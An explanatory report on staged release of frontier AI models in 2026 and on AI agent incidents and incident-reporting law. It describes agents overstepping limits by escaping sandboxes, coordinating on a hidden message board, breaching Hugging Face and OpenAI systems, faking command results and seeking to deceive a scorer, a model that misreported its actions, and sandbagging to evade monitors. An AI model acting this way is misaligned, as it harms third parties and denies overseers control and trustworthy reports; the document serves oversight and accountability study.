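The restricted stage lasted six months in its original form. In October Anthropic merged it into the three-tier programme described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware. The middle tier lets organisations carry out authorised attacks on systems. The highest has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests power grids, flight systems and payment networks between banks. These tiers are closer to permanent licences than to steps towards general access.

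By Anthropic's count, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* notes that the partner figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher. These counts are strong evidence that the model could do what Anthropic feared, and that defenders could use the same ability.

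Far more flaws have been found than fixed, however. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws found. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company, was much harsher after examining Anthropic's public records in November. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), he counts 37,966 reported findings, of which Anthropic had published details of 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed. Since September the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The two counts of fixes probably cover different software, since companies can repair flaws in their own products without entering them in Anthropic's public record.

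People have to check each report, and there are not enough people to do it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by early October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

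Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he attributes to Anthropic. The danger may have been overstated, or defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the restriction. It's impossible to tell from this number without a comparable period in which attackers also had the model.

Anthropic warned at launch, in a statement that Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* reproduces, that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI abilities would advance substantially within months. The staged release allowed some time for repairs, but much less than they require.

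### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for a similar reason. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks because it might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and used the time to strengthen safeguards before any outside customer had the model. The delay produced a measurable improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

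Once Astra was ready, OpenAI released it in short stages. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Advanced hacking abilities went first to a small group of testers, and vetted defenders were to get them later through a tier called Daybreak Blue. For most of the model's abilities, a few days of limited access could reveal a crash or an obvious jailbreak, but not a harm that takes two months to appear. In its two launch statements, OpenAI does not name any result from those days that would have delayed wider access.

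After release, OpenAI's monitoring system checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, which in principle could provide evidence that a short release stage cannot. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from such adversarial tests. Still, they mean that a week in which monitoring finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it would have been for GPT-5.6 Sol.

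Google's restricted stage for Gemini 4 Argon lasted 13 days. When Google announced the model on 30 September, only members of its Fairwind programme had access. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains that Google vets members, limits use to approved teams and forbids members to share or resell access. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies among the defenders it wants to equip first.

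Google also wanted to learn about the model itself and planned to use feedback from early testers to strengthen the safeguards, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. However, the only concrete discovery in that report is a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, which earlier models had missed. Like most of the results from Mythos Preview, it concerns weaknesses in other people's software, not faults in the model.

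Google's public criterion for widening access was vague. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google would do so once it was convinced the model was robust enough. It opened Argon to developers and businesses on 13 October, the date of Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that paying users of the Gemini app also got access, but free users did not. Google did have internal thresholds, and the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes its statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". But he complains that he often could not tell what the scores in Google's safety report meant. He also found that Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models did, which makes evidence from ordinary use more valuable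 and a 13-day stage harder to justify.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a testing stage preventing a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and that it tended to exceed what the user had authorised. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

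This was a costly decision for a company under commercial pressure. It kept a known fault away from customers, which is evidence for the value of the internal stage. But Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI has given no figure for that bar, so outsiders can't tell whether the company applied a rule set in advance or made a judgement at the time.

The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) places the launch days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's High level for speeding up AI development, and it is available to ordinary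 subscribers. It may well have met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed, but customers cannot check this without a published number.

### Who goes first?

Vetted security teams are a sensible first audience for a model that can hack, but the developer can learn little from them about the criminals who might attack with it or the teenagers who might come to depend on it. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing a random sample of ordinary customers for a later stage, as in a medical trial. It still cannot recruit criminals, so red teams have to stand in for them.

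Restricted access also gives power to those who have it. For six months, Anthropic's partners could search their own products, and potentially their competitors', for flaws with a tool that others could not buy. Anthropic and the US government now decide together who may enter its highest tier, so a foreign hospital or power company depends on both. Releasing the tool to everyone would have given it to attackers on the first day, so some inequality is hard to avoid while the danger is real. That inequality becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts. Opening the lowest tier to maintainers of open-source software and to researchers with a record of reporting flaws was a good step.

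Auditors' dependence on the developer can also distort the evidence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that auditors may fear losing early access if they report unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board decide who receives a model early, which would also help bring in a wider range of uses. This is a good answer to favouritism, but the board would need to work quickly if developers keep allowing only days between stages.

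### Rivals with similar models

A developer that holds back a model gains little if a competitor releases an equivalent one. GPT-2 had imitators within months. In 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as an expansion of its own trusted access programme (Çelebi, 2026, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*). OpenAI restricted that model too, so the competition did not immediately end the head start gained by holding back Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had sold its model to everyone, Anthropic's caution would have protected very little.

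Releasing a model in stages can be worthwhile even if rivals do not agree to do the same. The faults that GPT-6.1 Astra showed were specific to that model, so holding it back protected OpenAI's customers whatever other companies did. Staging protects people much less from dangers that come from an ability several companies are about to have. In that case, a stage is useful only until the least cautious developer releases a model with that ability, unless companies or governments agree on common steps.

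### When the weights are out

A developer can return a hosted model to an earlier stage of release, but not once the weights are public, because it cannot make other people install a correction. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that they leaked after 12 days.

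Open weights also limit what a developer can learn from the earlier stages. A low rate of harmful answers on a company's servers depends partly on filters and safety training, and people who download a model can remove both. According to the Centre for Future Generations essay *Why we should regulate AI before development*, removing the safety training can cost as little as 200 dollars. Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore test what the model can do after someone has retrained it for harm, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2.

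Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it without the developer's permission, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that people can adapt an open model to languages with too little text of their own. Most of these benefits remain if the developer delays publication, but the harm from publishing too early may be permanent, so open weights belong at the end of the sequence and need the strictest stopping rule.

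### Risks before the first public stage

CFG argues that a dangerous model could be stolen or released by accident before anyone outside the company is meant to use it, and that governments should therefore intervene before development, not only before release. Internal use also carries risks, because staff may give a model access to code and company systems that no customer would give it. Yet companies may hold a model to a lower standard at this stage. Jain described OpenAI's bar as particularly high for models it releases to users, and Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to review Mythos Preview before wider internal use.

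Developers should treat internal use as a release stage like any other, with its own monitoring and stopping rule. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Since Astra, a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and the company monitors everything the model does internally, including its reasoning. But an evaluation before internal use would still come too late for failures during training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was still in training and was supposed to work offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

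## What went unforeseen in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. Both companies had foreseen the basic danger, which is why they meant these tests to run offline. But the scale of the first attack surprised specialists, because about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart carried it out together. The harm in both cases occurred during testing, so no decision about release could have prevented it.

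### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

Two long accounts of the Hugging Face attack appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), presents the findings of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The test was ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent receives a program with a flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from getting help with hacking. For protection, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. Agents could still install software from a shared internal package store, which fetched it from outside.

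About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents were given an exercise they could not solve. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI later found that 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

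### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May an agent was given a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to get onto the internet by breaking into the package store. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

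On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The run continued until the agents' heavy activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the full extent of the break-in, closed the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the store. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It says its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

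Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The two failures need different remedies. Better monitoring helps when nobody has noticed a sign, but on 27 June people had noticed and understood much of what was happening.

OpenAI regards the attack as much as a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a good score. During one of the training runs behind the research model, serious unauthorised exchanges between agents became much more frequent. OpenAI learned this only after the attack, when it searched the reasoning that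 models had written during training.

### From a message board to an attack

Agents got past the rebuilt store's restrictions in just under two days. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible started a new message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. Submitting it would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI had not set up a check on how they obtained it. But their instructions required them to use the intended flaw, and after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Some deliberately risked failing their own exercise to get information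 for the others.

This search led them to Hugging Face, where they looked for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials openly available online. Agents began to extract data from the company's servers on 11 July and were soon running their own programs there. Within 13 hours of taking over the first server process, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and copied four private collections of source code. Many agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

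Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would mean manipulating a real person. In some 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

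Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. His account fits the evidence on motive, but Hugging Face still had to treat the intrusion as it would any other attack.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe.

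On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about another incident. Agents running on a different internal model had picked up material left behind by the earlier agents, regained administrator access to the package store and moved into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets. While containing the incident, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

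OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but an alert on 27 June had not been enough. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this change to the default response may matter more.

### Where the two accounts differ

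OpenAI's report explains the attack as an attempt to find solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. The motive matters in practice because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that already have them and are trying to deceive the scorer.

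The accounts also seem to conflict over whether agents altered the evidence. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. These findings may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent rewrote the logs afterwards. Wijk and colleagues found no successful rewriting either, and the fakes they saw were small and obvious tests. They could not rule out better fakes, which would be harder to detect.

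Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the events of May, the company's safeguards and its response to the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. There was so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

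For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that, while editing, they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the report's LessWrong version blamed OpenAI for the investigation's restrictive terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR itself has proposed broader inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR estimates that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

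As a result, outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of the facts that matter most in judging what was foreseeable. No independent party has examined why staff let the June run continue or how many people at the company knew about the message board.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. As at OpenAI, the models had to capture a flag. They were told that they were in a simulated environment with no internet access, but the environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner.

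The three models responded differently to real systems. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes the Claude Opus 4.7 case as the most serious. The model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

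This reverses the usual problem of evaluation awareness. The models had been told that the setting was artificial when it was not, so actions suited to an exercise caused real damage. The research model stopped, which shows that a model can correct this mistake, but the other two cases show that a developer can't rely on models to do so.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Checking whether the test environment could reach an outside website would have been far easier and would have exposed the error before any model used it.

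Anthropic found the incidents quickly once it started looking, but the earliest had been in its records since April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, it began the review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything and might never have known without the review.

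### How long discovery and disclosure took

The disclosure dates below are the dates when the developer itself announced each incident. OpenAI disclosed the message board in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions.

| Event | Began | Developer discovered it | Affected parties told | Public told | Start to public disclosure |
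|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board among OpenAI's agents | 12 May | about 26 May | – | 5 August | 85 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks |

Most of the delay in Anthropic's case came before the company discovered what had happened. It told the public about a week later, and OpenAI did so a day after linking its agents to Hugging Face. However, a team at OpenAI had seen the message board ten weeks before the public heard of it. At the time it probably looked like an oddity of training with no outside victim, but it would still have been a useful warning for other developers running many agents on shared systems.

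Two other cases also appear to have taken months to come to light, though their dates are less certain. An AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal in Australia on 18 June. The agent's developer learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. In about the third week of September, Google confirmed an incident that had occurred in a test in May. The dates alone do not show whether anyone had foreseen either failure.

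These cases are too few to show how common such incidents are or how long they usually take to discover. They came to light because a victim noticed, an alarm went off or a company searched its records and published what it found. A developer that never looked would have nothing to disclose and might appear safer than Anthropic. The company at fault also wrote most of each account. OpenAI had reasons to stress how unusual the circumstances were, and Anthropic had reasons to stress the misconfiguration. Admissions that count against a company, such as OpenAI's about the June alert, are more credible than its reassurances.

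### Could the developers have foreseen it?

A failure may be unforeseeable, foreseen but judged unlikely, or foreseen but not guarded against. The Hugging Face attack combined several failures from more than one of these categories.

| Failure | What people knew beforehand | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat when a task is impossible | Long-standing research; OpenAI's training runs in May | Foreseen and left unguarded |
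| Agents escape the rebuilt sandbox | Earlier escapes in May and June | Foreseen but judged unlikely |
| About 700 agents attack a company together | A message board, but nothing on this scale | Close to unforeseeable in its scale |
| Anthropic's test models reach real systems | The tests depended on being offline | Foreseen and left unguarded |

Cheating was the easiest to predict. OpenAI has studied it for about a decade, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), published in May, had found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. OpenAI knew that agents might look for shortcuts, but it gave persistent agents a large set of exercises, including impossible ones, and let some of the agents work for days.

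It had also foreseen escape, since it built the sandbox partly to prevent unauthorised network activity. When it discovered the June break-in on 5 July, it closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests within two days. That suggests it thought another escape unlikely, although its report does not describe the decision that way. Nobody could have named the unknown flaw that agents would use next, but it was reasonable to expect them to find a second one, because their task was to find flaws in software and they had already found one in the package store.

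The argument that the attack was unforeseeable rests on its scale. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong even after she knew the attack had happened. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, and that talk of agents leaving notes for each other was garbled or described something incidental. If a specialist could underestimate the attack after it happened, it is hard to blame OpenAI's staff for not foreseeing it.

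The usual way of testing models also misses this kind of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board on its own. A test of 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run of 20,000 would have an 86% chance. One board is enough for the behavior to spread, because other agents can find it and join. The formula for rare failures assumes that each agent acts independently, so it can estimate the chance that a first agent starts a board, but not how many others will follow.

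OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent and had encountered impossible tasks and messages from other agents in May, though the combination may have been unexpected. On 27 June, responders could see that the agents were outside their limits and that stopping them was the safer choice, without having to predict the attack.

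Hindsight makes that choice look easier than it was. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff receive or how many turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped work at every alert would get little testing done. But pausing a test is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product that customers depend on. Collingridge's dilemma also did not apply in late June, because some people at OpenAI knew enough to justify stopping one evaluation while that was still easy. The leaders who might have treated the message board as serious did not understand what the responders had seen.

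Cotra has since warned that agents will probably be able, within about six months, to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. This is a personal judgement about an ability that is changing quickly, with no calculation behind it, and the agents in July made little effort to hide from people. But the warning is specific enough for developers to prepare for, so they could not later call such an event unforeseeable.

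OpenAI points out that the products its customers use have protections that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. A developer cannot keep all of these protections on while measuring what a model can do, because some would change the result. But a monitoring system that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff does not lower the agents' scores. OpenAI already used such monitoring, mainly for its staff's coding agents, but had not extended it to most of its research tests.

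## Does incident reporting prevent repeated harm?

Incident reporting can help one developer avoid repeating another's failure, but only if those who receive a report learn what went wrong and change what they do. In July 2026 it partly worked. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own three breaches. But two days after that, the agents in AISI's test began their unsanctioned actions, and in September an OpenAI agent again got round its network restrictions.

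### From a failure to a changed practice

For incident reporting to prevent repeated harm, someone must notice the failure, someone must report it, an analyst must find the cause, and other people with similar systems must hear about it and change their practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole process then works 33% of the time, and making one step perfect raises that to only 41%. A law that improves only the reporting step would therefore have a limited effect.

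Developers cannot rely on automated monitoring to detect every failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The signs of a failure may also be spread across the company that made the model, the one that hosts it and the one that built a product on it.

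Once somebody notices a failure, they have to decide whether it counts as an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that led to harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID) also accepts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how to count one fault that harms many people slightly or recurs in many products.

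Finding the cause of an incident requires information that outsiders seldom have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent failures into three groups: the system itself, including its training; the context, such as an unclear task or a malicious web page; and errors in the agent's understanding or decisions. For example, an agent might read a hidden instruction on a web page and send a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could filter what the agent reads, or the user's employer could block the site. To decide which remedy would work, an investigator needs logs of the agent's actions and reasoning, its standing instructions and details of its tools. Public databases usually lack this information because companies consider it sensitive. Companies may also not have kept it, because storing conversations reduces users' privacy.

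One developer's warnings are useful even to its competitors, because models share weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that a jailbreak written for one language model often works on others.

Incident reporting can prevent repeated harm only if somebody can act on the reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares self-driving cars with deepfakes. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber suspended all its self-driving operations and several US states investigated. That was possible because a few identifiable companies ran the cars under government permits. Deepfake software had been copied thousands of times before any regulator took an interest, and nobody can recall the copies. Platforms that distribute the videos still have some control. Abraham and colleagues found a significant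 fall in their measure of deepfake risk after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

### What the public databases contain

Two collections hold most public records of AI incidents, and both depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts submissions from the public, and its editors support them with news reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search the news.

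The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, drawn from about 5,300 reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD's monitor shows a sharper increase since January 2025.

The OECD's figures need particular care because one event can appear many times. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, and three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

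Both collections favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm. They can also lag behind events. In the AIID data that Abraham and colleagues used, the delay between an incident and its report averaged 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

California offers a rare chance to check press reports against a compulsory record, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. From 2019 to early 2025, AIID's count from press reports never exceeded four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state's register recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIID, whose count appears to include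 a few incidents outside California and some with Teslas under human supervision. Even so, a count based on news reports would have been a poor guide to whether collisions were rising or falling.

People treat such counts as measurements anyway. AIID claimed in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported the claim as the finding of a study.

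### The denominator problem

A rise in reports can mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that people use them more, or that people report a larger share of the harm. In symbols:

Reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

If reports double while use triples, reports per use fall by a third. That suggests the system has become safer per use, provided that people report the same share of harms as before. If that share has halved, harms have quadrupled, and harm per use has risen by a third.

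Drug safety shows how small the reported share can be. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, 100 reports would represent about 1,700 reactions. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98% unreported, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI incidents in general, so multiplying an AI database's total by a figure from medicine would be guesswork.

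Mengesha and colleagues estimate use and harm separately and track how each changes. They applied the method to conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
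| Conversations with a harmful reply (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | down by 44% |

By these estimates, each conversation became safer, but the total number of harmful replies still grew. Someone who saw only the AIID count would think chatbots had become much more dangerous.

The totals are rough, partly because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave differently. OpenAI had also measured harmful replies in especially challenging conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The trend is more reliable than the totals because comparing two years cancels out any constant error. When the team simulated its uncertainty, it found a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per use fell, and a 10% chance that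 both had grown. The trend was too unclear to classify in the remaining 31% or so.

The method sorts each kind of harm by these two trends. A harm is "escalating" if use and harm per use are both growing, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is not. It is "concentrating" if use is falling but harm per use is growing, and "receding" if neither is growing. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try, and few failed attempts are reported.

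Abraham and colleagues borrow from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. They place each type of incident in one of six phases, running from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to a harm that is rare because controls work. Their statistical method corrects for late reports, growing use and media attention. They used it to assign phases to self-driving incidents from AIID and, separately, from California's register. The results agreed in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They therefore want experts to choose the phase, with the statistics as one input. That is sensible, but they demonstrated it by interpreting a history they already knew, which does not show how well an independent panel would do.

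Their case studies also show that the conclusions depend heavily on how well use is measured. For self-driving cars, they had data on miles driven. Incidents stayed roughly level while incidents per mile appeared to fall, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27). For deepfakes, they had to use the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted figures suggest that the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. That date is tentative because a project's popularity among programmers is a weak measure of how many fake videos people make.

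AI companies could supply much better figures, since they know how many people use their products and for how long, but they publish little of this. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which major developers scored an average of 15% for information about the effects of their models in use. Requiring developers to publish basic usage figures would make every existing incident count more informative.

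### What the law requires

The European Union and California both have binding duties to report, but they differ in what they cover and how fast developers must act.

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | National authorities | No requirement |
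| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office | No requirement |
| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

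In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 of the AI Act has no schedule of reporting deadlines, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets one for companies that sign it. Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, some providers send their Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

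Schwab and colleagues conclude that no AI provider outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious incidents. That is true only of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which exclude the United States and China. SB 53 does impose such a duty. Its text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
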